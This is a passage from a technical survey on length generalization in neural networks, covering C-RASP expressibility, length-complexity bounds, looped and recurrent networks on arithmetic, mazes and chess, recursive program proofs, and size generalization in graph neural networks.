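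The team also shows that the theorem does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding n-digit numbers. Suppose Alice has the first half of a string of 2N symbols and Bob has the second half. For any rule the theorem covers, Alice can send Bob a message of about log N bits, and he can finish the computation himself. To check whether the two halves are identical, he would need all of Alice's half. The team derives both results from this limit, and the result for addition fits the trouble transformers had with long sums before anyone marked the digit columns.

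Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested extrapolation on strings of 101 to 150. The tasks included 17 regular languages, which are the languages a finite automaton can recognize. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and changes state as it reads a string one symbol at a time. The team found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers extrapolated on the 13 and failed on the four. The test was only partly blind, because the team searched for training settings that worked well up to length 100, although the strings of 101 to 150 symbols played no part in that choice.

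C-RASP has since become the standard formalism for such questions, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express a given regular language, so researchers no longer have to look for programs by hand. The procedure separates even languages that look almost the same. For example, transformers extrapolate on strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa, but not on strings made of ab and aabb.

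The difference comes from whether counting can detect every illegal block. A program can keep a running total that goes up by 1 at each a and down by 1 at each b. A block bbaa takes the total to −1, −2, −1 and back to 0, so the total is at −1 twice and at −2 once. The program can check that the total stays between −2 and 1, that it ends at 0, and that whenever it returns to 0 it has been at −1 exactly twice as often as at −2. Any illegal block breaks this equality the next time the total reaches 0. With ab and aabb, no such equality holds, because the total reaches 2 in one block but not in the other. The total takes each value exactly as often in the illegal string ab·aababb as in the legal string aabb·aabb.

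### Length complexity

The theorem of Huang and colleagues gives no value for N₀. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how long the training strings must be for a rule of given complexity. They assume that every rule has a written description in some fixed system, and that each description has a complexity, such as its length. Let F(c) be the set of rules with a description of complexity at most c. The length complexity of this set is

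N(c) is the smallest n such that any two different rules f and f′ in F(c) give different answers on some string of at most n symbols.

No learner can be guaranteed to find the intended rule from strings shorter than N(c), because two different rules in F(c) agree on all of those strings and either could be the intended one. Strings of length up to N(c) are enough if the learner gets the correct label for every one of them. It can then try descriptions from the simplest upwards and output the first that fits all the labels, because every other rule at most as complex as the intended one mislabels at least one of these strings.

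Strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to distinguish any two finite automata with c states that compute different rules. Parity needs two states, one for even and one for odd, so strings of up to two symbols suffice. Over the alphabet {a, b} there are only seven such strings, including the empty string, and their labels rule out every other rule that a two-state automaton can compute. A transformer trained on strings of up to 50 symbols has far more data and still doesn't learn parity. The labels can therefore single out the intended rule when simplicity is measured by number of states, even though the training process follows a different standard of simplicity.

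N(c) is a definite number for every c, because there are only finitely many descriptions to compare, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone can calculate it or even an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable upper bound exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions define the same rule.

Suppose a formula gives a sufficient length for every c. Then we can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule by calculating the length for the larger of their complexities and comparing the rules on every string up to that length. If they agree on all of these strings, they are the same rule. Conversely, suppose an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule. Then we can list all the descriptions of complexity at most c and use the algorithm to discard the pairs that define the same rule. The rules in each remaining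 pair must disagree on some string, so we can find the shortest such string by checking strings in order of length. N(c) is the length of the longest string found this way.

No such algorithm exists for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages. No program can decide in general whether two of these grammars define the same language, so no formula can give a sufficient training length for them, even though a sufficient length exists for every c.

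### The price of a late departure

All of these results depend on how simple a rival rule can be while still matching the intended rule on every checked example. For any intended rule, one such rival gives the same answers on strings of up to N symbols and rejects everything longer. An automaton's only memory is its state, so it needs about N states to detect that a string has passed N symbols. A limit on the number of states therefore keeps N small, and short strings are enough to distinguish the rival from the intended rule.

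A C-RASP program can do the same by adding the condition that the number of symbols so far is at most N. N takes only about log₂N digits to write in binary. A rival that departs from the intended rule after a million symbols is about 20 digits longer than that rule, and one that departs after a billion is about 30 digits longer. Limiting the program's length to c therefore allows rivals that agree with the intended rule up to roughly 2^c symbols.

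*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for one important class of programs, training strings of length exponential in the program's size are always enough and sometimes necessary. All coefficients in these programs are positive, so they can compare a count with a fixed number but not with another growing count. For instance, they can check whether a string has at least 1,000 a's, but they can't compute majority. The class matches transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, even inside attention. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognize the strings with at least 2^p a's, but on strings shorter than 2^p symbols it gives the same answers as a rule that rejects everything.

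Full C-RASP, which matches transformers that don't round inside attention, is worse because it can multiply. Yang and colleagues use Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure to decide whether an equation such as x² + y² = z³ has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists.

For any such equation, the team constructs a C-RASP program that accepts exactly the strings that spell out a solution, where the value of x is the number of x's in the string. The hard part is multiplication. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string is

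xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The example string has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters are helper symbols that let the program check the size of each block. At every lowercase y, the z's must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and at every capital Y, the z's and Z's must be equal. Checking these conditions takes only two levels of counting, which corresponds to two transformer layers.

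If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. If it has one, the program rejects every string until the first one that encodes a solution. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, so none exists. By the equivalence Chen and colleagues proved, there is also no computable bound on the training length. Short programs can agree on all strings up to such great lengths that N(c) grows faster than any computable function.

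Chen and colleagues did find bounds for simpler C-RASP programs. For programs that make a single comparison, with constants no larger than T, strings of length proportional to T² are enough. They also found a bound for some two-layer programs that don't use certain constant terms, such as the 4 in #[a] − #[b] ≤ 4. Yang and colleagues prove that programs with this restriction can't check whether brackets are balanced when nesting depth is limited, though ordinary two-layer programs can.

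| How the rule is written | Complexity | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | c states | 2c − 2 |
| C-RASP, one comparison | constants up to T | proportional to T² |
| C-RASP, restricted two-layer programs | constants up to T, K first-layer comparisons | T to a power proportional to K |
| C-RASP with positive coefficients, or fixed-precision transformers | size of the program or network | exponential |
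| C-RASP with two or more layers | size of the program | no computable bound |
| Context-free grammar | size of the grammar | no computable bound |

### Counting examples as well as symbols

Parity with a limit on the number of a's seemed to contradict the theory. Consider the strings with an even number of a's and at most 2k of them. A C-RASP program can simply list the permitted totals:

#[a] = 0 or #[a] = 2 or … or #[a] = 2k

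Huang and colleagues' theorem therefore predicts extrapolation for any fixed k, but in experiments, transformers failed even at moderate values such as k = 50.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the number of examples required. The program above has k + 1 comparisons, so its size grows in proportion to k. A program for the threshold task, which checks whether a string has more than k a's, needs one comparison, #[a] > k, and its size grows only with log k. The team proves that the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the program, so the upper bound is exponential in k for bounded parity but only polynomial in k for the threshold task. In their experiments, transformers extrapolated almost perfectly on the threshold task and failed on bounded parity.

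Earlier results gave a far larger limit, because if the training strings have to be exponentially long, the number of possible strings is doubly exponential. Zetzsche and colleagues noticed that a learner doesn't need all of them. Any two different programs with positive coefficients, or with one layer, disagree on some string that has a short compressed description, such as "ab repeated 1,000 times, then b", and there are only exponentially many short descriptions. The strings themselves can still be exponentially long, so the method reduces the number of labels but not the length of the longest labelled strings. The result makes the failure on bounded parity unsurprising, but because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that transformers need that many examples.

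### Short strings that stand in for long ones

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derive a sufficient length for the checked examples from how transformers work. Given two transformers, f and g, and any long string x, they construct a shorter string z on which each transformer gives nearly the same output as on x. If f and g agree on all short strings, they agree on z, so they must nearly agree on x.

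A short string can stand in for a long one because attention computes averages. In a simple one-layer network, the output depends mainly on the proportions of the different symbols and on the last few symbols. If 70% of a 10,000-symbol string are a's, a ten-symbol string with seven a's can produce much the same average. For one-layer networks with finite precision, the sufficient length is of the order of

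max{ 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε² }

In these bounds, p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between two attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, and |Σ| is the number of different symbols. The positional scheme repeats every Δ places and has local effects up to τ places back, and ε is the permitted difference between the outputs. Larger weights, more symbols and a smaller permitted difference require longer training strings.

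Izzo and colleagues also have a bound for two-layer networks. It is consistent with the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues because it covers only networks in which small changes in the averages lead to small changes in the output. C-RASP programs don't have to meet this condition. In a string of a million symbols, such a program can switch its answer when the number of a's rises from 500,000 to 500,001, and a ten-symbol string can't reproduce such a small change in the proportion of a's.

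### A few long examples against many short ones

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026), Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn combined the length and the number of examples in one bound. They study fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. For any two such transformers, there is a length C such that if they agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on every string.

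This is because such a network can only accumulate information. One of the team's test tasks is to say whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. As the network reads, it can add letters to the set it has seen but never has to remove one. Henry and colleagues show that an automaton with the same property can track whether two networks have disagreed yet. Once the automaton leaves a state it never returns, so the longest possible chain of states limits how long strings need to be to give every kind of behaviour a chance to appear. C is an upper limit on the length of that chain.

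If the training strings are shorter than C, the theory guarantees nothing about longer ones, however many examples there are. In the alphabet task, the rule "always answer no" is correct on every string of fewer than 15 letters. At exactly 15 letters, a random string contains the whole alphabet about three times in a million, so even a large training set could easily have no example that rules this rule out. At 75 letters, about 92% of random strings contain the whole alphabet.

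Their error bound expresses this trade-off. Suppose a learner trains on N random strings of up to K symbols and fits all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on random strings of up to M symbols, for any M ≥ K, is at most

ρ · B_δ / (N · a_C(K))

- N is the number of training examples, so doubling it halves the bound.
- a_C(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries, each with a 1/s chance, where s is the number of different symbols. It is a lower limit on the chance that a random string is long enough to show the final behaviour of both networks.
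- B_δ = B log|𝔽| + 3 log(2/δ), where B grows with the size of the networks and |𝔽| is the number of values that the precision allows.
- ρ = s/(s − 1), which is never more than 2.

For K below C, a_C(K) is zero and there is no bound. With two symbols and C = 20, a_C(K) is about one in a million at K = 20 and 0.56 at K = 40. Doubling the string length from 20 to 40 therefore has the same effect on the bound as multiplying the number of examples by roughly 590,000. Longer strings add little beyond K = 40, since a_C(K) is a probability and can't exceed 1. Henry and colleagues also prove that the error does follow this pattern for some families of rules, so the pattern isn't just the result of a loose bound.

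They tested the predictions with ordinary training on three kinds of task: detecting a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, detecting a complete alphabet, and listing which symbols have followed the current one so far. They used ten seeds and kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly. To generalize to strings five times as long as those in training, networks needed longer examples, and more of them, when the rule was more complex. Longer training strings substantially reduced the number of examples required. Network size made relatively little difference, although the bound rises with it.

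The experiments support the shape of the bound but not its numerical values. The constants depend on |𝔽|, which is enormous at normal precision, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a sufficient training length for a real model.

### What the bounds take for granted

Length complexity depends on the hardest pair of rules in a class, and most pairs differ on much shorter inputs. The impossibility result is therefore consistent with transformers extrapolating on majority, as they do. It rules out a general method for computing a guaranteed sufficient training length from a limit on program size. Yang and colleagues note that extrapolation in experiments has always been partial, such as from 50 symbols to 150 or from 40 to 500, with accuracy falling at greater lengths.

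The learners are idealized as well. Some are given the label of every string up to a certain length, and most pick the simplest rule that fits. Henry and colleagues instead mostly analyse a learner that draws random weights until a network fits the data. Yang and colleagues argue that if a guarantee is impossible under such favourable conditions, ordinary training on limited data can't provide one either. They are right about guarantees, but ordinary training might still happen to favour the intended rule in a particular case. It might also favour a rival when the idealized learner would not, as shown by the addition runs that fitted the same data and then diverged on longer sums.

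All these theorems also assume that the labels are correct. A learner that works by elimination discards any rule that conflicts with a label, so a single wrong label will make it discard the intended rule for good.

The remaining assumption is a known limit on c, the complexity of the intended rule. Without one, the simplest-first learner still eventually finds the right rule, but nobody can tell when it has. If every label so far has been "reject", the intended rule might be to reject everything, or to accept a single string one symbol longer than any in the training data. Chen and colleagues note that even the class of all finite languages has this problem. Only a limit on c rules out such alternatives, and that limit has to come from knowledge of the task.

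## Mazes and sums solved by networks that run for more steps

Other tasks besides parity have natural methods that take more steps as the input grows. For example, tracing a route through a larger maze means repeating the same kind of step more often. Researchers can build this repetition into a network by applying one block of layers repeatedly, using each pass's output as the next pass's input. They call such networks recurrent, or looped if the block is part of a transformer. A network trained on small instances with few passes can then run the same weights for more passes on large ones.

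### The Neural GPU and long carries

An early success was the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. It writes the whole input into a grid of numbers, then repeatedly updates every cell from the values of its neighbours. It makes n updates for an input of n symbols. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors in tests up to 2,000 bits. On addition, the best rival network scored 88% at 100 bits and 0% at 200. However, the success depended on a large search in which they trained 729 networks with different settings and seeds, and usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits.

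*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) extended the method to decimal multiplication with larger networks and a curriculum, a schedule that raises the difficulty of training problems over time. The networks learned to multiply in base 2, then base 4, then base 10.

They also found that networks with over 99% accuracy on long random sums failed when a carry had to travel far. Here is a sum of that kind:

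444,444,444,445 + 555,555,555,555 = 1,000,000,000,000

The ones digits add up to 10 and every other column adds up to 9, so the carry runs through all eleven remaining columns. If the last digit of the first number were 4, the answer would be 999,999,999,999.

Random tests almost never include such a sum, because each extra column makes a chain of carries ten times rarer. About one in 2.5 billion random 100-digit sums has a carry that passes through eleven columns, and about 96% have no carry that passes through even three. The test numbers are five times as long as the training numbers, but their carries are hardly longer.

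Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. For another 5.5% it was at least 33, and the best network reached 112. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the training length. When trained this way on 20-digit numbers, these networks usually handled a carry of 20 digits but not one of 30.

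A network that multiplied random 100-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy could compute 2 × 2 but fail when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network got 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits wrong in this format. Networks trained with different random seeds failed on different pairs, so averaging several of them could remove these errors, but not the errors on long carries, which every network made.

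The team found these faults by testing inputs they knew to be unusual or difficult for arithmetic. When nobody understands a task that well, testers may not know which inputs to try.

### More passes for larger mazes

The Neural GPU ties the number of passes to the length of the input. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) set the number independently of input length, so that they could train a network with few passes and test it with more. They tried this on three tasks.

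In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of bits and marks, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. This is parity with a label at every position, so the training data include all the intermediate results. The networks trained on 32-bit strings. With about as many passes as in training, they solved 25–35% of 40-bit strings. With more passes, accuracy on longer strings rose above 90%. Ordinary networks with up to 528 separate layers solved no more than 53% of 40-bit strings.

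The second task was to mark the shortest path through a picture of a maze, with every pixel correct. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 passes solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and over 70% with five more passes. The third task was to find the best move in chess puzzles. The networks trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles, as rated by human attempts, and extra passes helped only modestly on harder ones. Harder chess puzzles don't have larger boards, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a puzzle's rating may be a poor measure of how much computation it needs.

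### Overthinking

These networks often got worse if they ran for too long. Each pass works on the output of the previous one, so small distortions can build up until the network has lost the details of the problem. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, and they made two changes to prevent it.

The first, recall, feeds the original problem back into the block on every pass. The second, progressive training, works as follows:

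- Run the network for a random number of passes, n, without adjusting the weights for them.
- Treat the result as a new starting point and run k more passes, where k is also random and n + k is at most 30.
- Adjust the weights so that these k passes lead to the correct solution.

The network therefore practises improving partial answers, including flawed ones. It also can't rely on counting passes, because the starting point varies.

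The table shows the best average accuracy of each version after training on 32-bit strings or 9×9 mazes.

| Version | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | 0% |
| Progressive training only | 11.3% | 0% |
| Recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% |
| Both | 97.1% | 97.3% |

The full method also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. It raised accuracy from 78.8% to 82.7% on chess puzzles slightly harder than those in training, but made little progress on much harder ones.

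With both changes, the network settles on an answer and stays there, so nobody has to choose exactly when to stop it. Bansal and colleagues tested this by running a network on a 13×13 maze for 50 passes, then replacing its internal state with one from a different maze. The network still solved the original maze every time, while networks without recall never recovered.

Success at one large size didn't guarantee success at a larger one. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained networks with a different loss that penalized slow solutions. These networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes. As in the addition studies, answers to large problems also influenced the design, because the team chose the width of its prefix-sum network partly by its accuracy on 512-bit strings.

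The large mazes also resemble the small ones in having exactly one route between any two cells, because the program that generates them carves passages by depth-first search. A rule that fills in dead ends will therefore find the labelled path in these mazes at any size. In a maze with loops, the same rule can leave several routes open and fail to identify the shortest. Testing on larger mazes from the same generator therefore can't show whether a network has learned to find the shortest path or only to fill in dead ends.

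### Two runs that agree at 13×13

Runs that differ only in their seed can perform differently on mazes, as they do on addition. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with recall on 9×9 mazes. With standard training, accuracy was 99.88% at 13×13, with no visible difference between seeds. At 31×31 it averaged 73.9%, because one run solved nearly every maze and another levelled off at about 48%.

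Their alternative, DART, changes the training signal. It slightly blurs the correct solution with random noise to make the target. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish these blurred solutions from the main network's outputs for the same puzzle, and the main network learns to produce outputs that the critic scores highly. All the labels still come from easy problems. DART reached 99.9% at 31×31 with almost no variation. Label smoothing, a much simpler method that moves a little of the target probability to wrong answers, reached 98.2%.

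Accuracy was less stable on chess. With standard training, it reached 80.8% on harder puzzles after 30 passes but had fallen to 0.9% by pass 50. In a sample of 512 puzzles, the network had the right move at some point in 85% of them, but it didn't end with the right move in any. These networks had recall, so recall alone doesn't prevent overthinking. DART raised peak accuracy to 84.8%, but accuracy still fell to 11.1%. With progressive training, accuracy reached 83.5% and stayed there.

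Tran and colleagues also tried DART on Sudoku, training on puzzles with 20% of the cells blank and testing on puzzles with 50% blank. DART raised accuracy from about 32% to 38%. They suggest that such puzzles need a way to check guesses and backtrack, which repeated refinement doesn't provide.

### Choosing when to stop

If a network's answer keeps changing from pass to pass, someone has to decide which pass to use. Schwarzschild and colleagues took the answer from the pass where the network was most confident. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) made stopping part of training in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*. They trained looped transformers on lengths below 20 and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60.

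They compared four schedules for the number of passes in training: always 20, equal to the input length, random within five of the input length, and learned. In the learned version, a small extra component assigns a probability to each stopping point. Training draws one stopping point at a time and raises the probability of those that lead to a low loss.

The table gives average accuracy on the longer inputs when each method uses its own stopping rule. The figures in brackets show the accuracy if someone who knows the correct answers picks the best pass for each input.

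| Passes in training | Binary addition | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 18% (34%) | 33% (62%) |
| Equal to input length | 14% (22%) | 44% (69%) |
| Random, near input length | 30% (31%) | 54% (56%) |
| Learned | 39% (45%) | 41% (43%) |

With fixed schedules, the network often produced the correct answer on some pass and then replaced it with a wrong one. Its accuracy was therefore lower at the scheduled stop than if a correct answer on any pass counted, and an overseer who can't recognize the correct answer gets only the lower figure. Random and learned stopping nearly closed this gap. Learned stopping also made results more consistent across seeds. On addition, the standard deviation between runs was 2.7 percentage points with learned stopping, compared with 9.9 when the number of passes equaled the input length.

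On the copying task, learned stopping was as consistent as random stopping but less accurate. Kuo and colleagues conclude that training can stabilize a computation that doesn't extrapolate. Someone without the answers can check whether an output stops changing as the network runs, but a stable output may still be wrong.

### What happens inside the loop

Researchers can also look for the repeated step itself. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied looped transformers that follow a chain of relations, such as "the employer of the mother of X". They trained the transformers on inputs of up to 12 symbols, with labels only for the final answer.

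In one design, a fixed position holds the current entity, and attention moves one relation further along the chain with each pass. Each relation carries an internal signal that distinguishes it from relations the network has already used. At the fourteenth relation of a longer chain, erasing this signal cut accuracy on that step to 9.4%. Restoring it with a value measured only at earlier positions brought accuracy back to 93.8%, so the network was reusing the same mechanism beyond the training length.

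At much greater lengths, the signal and the stored entity both degrade. The networks can do little to correct errors, so early ones persist and cause more. The maze networks, by contrast, recovered even after their whole state had been replaced. One likely reason is that a maze solver can recompute its answer from the picture at any time, while a network partway along a chain has to keep track of its place. Liang and colleagues also found that some correct long answers came from shortcuts in the task, without the intended intermediate results.

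### Memory outside the network

A network that runs for longer may also need more memory. State-space models, a family of alternatives to transformers, compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Infinity and Beyond* that such models therefore cannot solve tasks in which the number of likely answers grows without limit with problem size. Roughly, a memory with S possible states can lead to at most S different answers, however long the model reasons beforehand. Sums of two n-digit numbers have more than 10ⁿ possible answers, so any fixed S becomes too small as n grows.

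Tools remove this limit if the model can use them repeatedly. For arithmetic, the team let models move pointers along the text and read the digit at each pointer. They trained the models on complete records of the procedure, including every command. Mamba, a state-space model, learned from sums of up to 5 digits and made no errors at 1,000 digits. On multiplication by a one- or two-digit number, it extrapolated from 10 to 1,000 digits in the longer number, again with 100% accuracy. On networks of logical operations, it extrapolated from 10 nodes to 1,000 with 98% accuracy. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution roughly doubles in length with each disk, was harder. After training on up to 8 disks, the best model from ten random seeds solved 49% of puzzles with 12.

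Malach and colleagues also tried a simple programming task, fixing a known bug that affected several files. They trained models on successful repairs of programs with up to 16 functions. A transformer did better than a Mamba model of similar size on small programs in some settings, but Mamba kept more of its accuracy on larger programs, provided its training examples alternated between editing the code and running it.

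### Proof through recursion

All of these results come from tests, which can't cover every size. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) gives a proof instead. The paper uses the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a network that Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas designed to run small programs. At each step, the network reads a few symbols from a scratchpad and chooses the next action, such as writing a digit, moving a pointer or calling another program. It learns from complete records of the correct actions.

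The original addition program loops over the columns and keeps its internal state throughout. That state can come to depend on irrelevant details, such as how many columns it has processed. Cai and colleagues changed the training records so that the program handles one column, moves the pointers one column left and then calls itself to add the rest. Each call starts with a blank internal state, so its behaviour depends only on the symbols at the pointers.

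The proof then needs two checks:

- **Base case:** when no digits are left, the program stops.
- **Recursive cases:** for each possible pair of digits and carry, the program writes the correct digit and carry, moves one column and calls itself.

If the program is correct on n columns, it is also correct on n + 1, because it handles the first column correctly and leaves the other n to a new call. It is therefore correct at every length. Addition has only 200 distinct column steps, so a computer can run the trained network on all of them. The program also handles long carries correctly, because its input is the same whether a carry has come through one column or thirty. It cannot follow a rule that ignores everything beyond the twentieth column, because a call has no information about which column it is on.

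Cai and colleagues did the same for three sorting programs. One of them, bubble sort, sweeps repeatedly through a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order. It needed recursion inside each sweep as well, because longer lists take longer sweeps.

The method requires the designer to know how to reduce a large problem to a smaller one of the same kind, and the correct action in every case. Each call must face few enough distinguishable situations that all of them can be checked. Information may pass from one call to the next only through the scratchpad, and the basic operations, such as moving a pointer, must work exactly as specified. Cai and colleagues note that some tasks, such as controlling physical movement, may have infinitely many base cases. Recursion can still simplify these tasks, but checking a finite list of cases no longer proves that the program is correct.

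## Graph algorithms on larger graphs

Cai and colleagues could prove their addition program correct at every length because it has only 200 different situations to handle. Researchers have since proved a similar result for shortest paths on graphs, where low error on a few small examples can guarantee good answers at any size. For other graph problems, a network can make no errors on small graphs and still be wrong on every large one.

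A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. The nodes could be road junctions and the edges roads, and each edge can have a weight, such as the length of the road. A graph neural network (GNN) stores a vector for each node and updates all the vectors in rounds. In each round, it does the following for every node:

- It computes a message from each neighbour, using the neighbour's vector and the weight of the edge between them.
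- It combines the messages into one, for instance by taking their sum, mean or minimum.
- It computes the node's new vector from the combined message and the old vector.

The same small neural networks compute the messages and new vectors for every node, so a GNN trained on graphs of 20 nodes can run on a graph of 20,000. But information moves only one edge per round, so after d rounds a node's vector depends only on nodes up to d edges away.

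### One round as one step of an algorithm

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the distance from a source node to every other node. (Shortest paths are a common test problem, and experiments on iterated amplification use them too.) The distance starts at 0 for the source and at infinity for all other nodes. Each step then replaces every distance d(v) with

min over u of [ d(u) + w(u, v) ]

where w(u, v) is the weight of the edge between u and v, and u runs over v's neighbours and v itself, with w(v, v) = 0.

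An example graph has a source S, three other nodes A, B and C, and four edges: S–A (weight 5), S–B (weight 1), A–B (weight 2) and A–C (weight 1).

| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After step 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | ∞ |
| After step 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In step 2, A's distance falls from 5 to 3 because the route through B is shorter than the direct edge. The improvement reaches C one step later. After k steps, each number is the length of the shortest route with at most k edges.

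One round of a GNN performs one such step if each message is d(u) + w(u, v) and the network takes the minimum of the messages. The designer builds in the minimum operation, so the small networks only have to learn to add two numbers.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call this kind of match algorithmic alignment. A network aligns with an algorithm if the algorithm splits into parts that the network's modules can each learn from few training examples. They argue that GNNs do well on many reasoning tasks because the tasks resemble dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. Dudzik and Veličković (2022) point out in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* that the original work demonstrated the match for only one algorithm, Bellman-Ford. The theory also covers only how many examples a network needs, so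 it doesn't establish whether a network trained on small graphs will be right on large ones.

### When neighbourhoods change with size

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, prove that a network can fail on large graphs even when a GNN could solve the task at every size. Their argument has four steps:

1. They define the d-pattern of a node, which describes its surroundings up to d edges away. If the nodes carry no labels, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, meaning its number of neighbours. The 2-pattern adds the degrees of those neighbours, and so on.
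2. A GNN with d rounds always gives the same output for two nodes with the same d-pattern.
3. Different patterns can have any outputs. For any finite list of d-patterns and any choice of values for them, some GNN with d + 2 layers produces exactly those values.
4. Suppose every large graph contains a pattern that never occurs in the small ones. Some GNN then gives the right values on the familiar patterns and wrong values on the new ones. It solves the small graphs perfectly, and its error on the large graphs can be as big as one likes.

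Counting edges is a simple example. A GNN can find each node's degree in one round, add up the degrees and halve the total, which gives the correct count for every graph. Another network can compute the correct degree for nodes with up to N neighbours but a wrong one for nodes with more.

Yehudai and colleagues also studied training, since such a rival could exist without training finding it. They prove that a one-layer GNN trained to count edges on data with too little variety will, with probability 1, learn a rule that fails on graphs of other sizes. For example, if every node in the training graphs has three neighbours, the number of edges is always 1.5 times the number of nodes, so a network can fit the data perfectly by counting nodes and multiplying by 1.5. Penalizing large weights doesn't generally help, because the correct rule isn't usually the one with the smallest weights. In experiments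 on artificial graphs, GNNs did worse on large graphs the more the patterns in those graphs differed from those in training.

How much the patterns differ depends on how the graphs grow. If every pair of nodes has a 30% chance of an edge, the average degree is about 30 in a graph of 100 nodes and 60 in a graph of 200, so hardly any node in the larger graph has a degree found in the smaller one. In social networks, the best-connected people gain links as the network grows, while a road map can grow without more roads meeting at each junction.

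One of the team's remedies uses large graphs without labels. They trained on small and large graphs together and added a task about local patterns, whose answers a program can compute from the graph itself. Accuracy on large graphs rose by 4% on average across several real datasets. The gain is modest, but an overseer could use this method, since problems that people can't check are often available without their answers.

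### Small training sets that guarantee large answers

A guarantee has to exclude the rivals that Yehudai and colleagues construct. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, do this by limiting how complicated the network can be. They start with a one-round GNN that has only five adjustable values, a, b, c, m and n:

h(v) = σ( m · min over u of σ( a·d(u) + c·w(u, v) + b ) + n )

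The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network performs a Bellman-Ford step exactly if ma = 1, mc = 1 and mb + n = 0.

The training set consists of eight graphs, each a path of one or two edges. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these graphs, then on any graph of any size its output is within εd + ε of the correct value d. Because σ either passes a number through or outputs zero, the network follows one of four linear formulas on each training graph, and the eight graphs are enough to determine the formula and its values. The network has only five adjustable values, too few to represent a rule such as "add correctly unless the node has more than 100 neighbours".

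A larger network does have room, so the team adds a penalty to its loss, equal to a small number η times the number of non-zero weights. Suppose the network has L rounds, its small networks have m layers each, and it has to perform K steps of Bellman-Ford, where K is at most L. The argument then goes as follows:

- A network can perform the K steps perfectly with mL + mK + K non-zero weights.
- The training set includes graphs that no network with fewer non-zero weights can get right, so the lowest possible loss is η(mL + mK + K).
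- A network with a loss close enough to this minimum can't afford even one extra weight. Its calculation reduces to K simple updates, each with two adjustable numbers.
- The other training graphs are paths with various edge weights, and they force these numbers close to the correct values.

If the loss is within ε of the minimum, every K-step distance on any graph is correct to within a fraction Mε, where M is the number of nodes in the training graphs reachable from the source. Nerem and colleagues describe a low loss as a certificate. A trainer can check whether a run succeeded by calculating the minimum from the formula and comparing it with the final loss, without knowing the answer for any large graph. The addition studies had no such test.

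In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to other algorithms. Their general theorem requires both the algorithm and the trained network to give similar outputs for similar inputs, with a known limit on how fast the outputs can change. It also requires a finite training set that contains a close match for every possible input of any size. The network's error on a new input is then at most the sum of three small amounts: the difference between the network's outputs on the new input and its match, the network's error on the match, and the difference between the correct outputs for the two inputs.

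A finite set of graphs can cover graphs of every size if the network combines messages by their mean, minimum or maximum. For instance, the average over a thousand neighbours can be close to the average over ten. This applies to PageRank, which scores the importance of web pages. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, 29 rounds bring the scores within 0.01 of their final values, however many pages there are.

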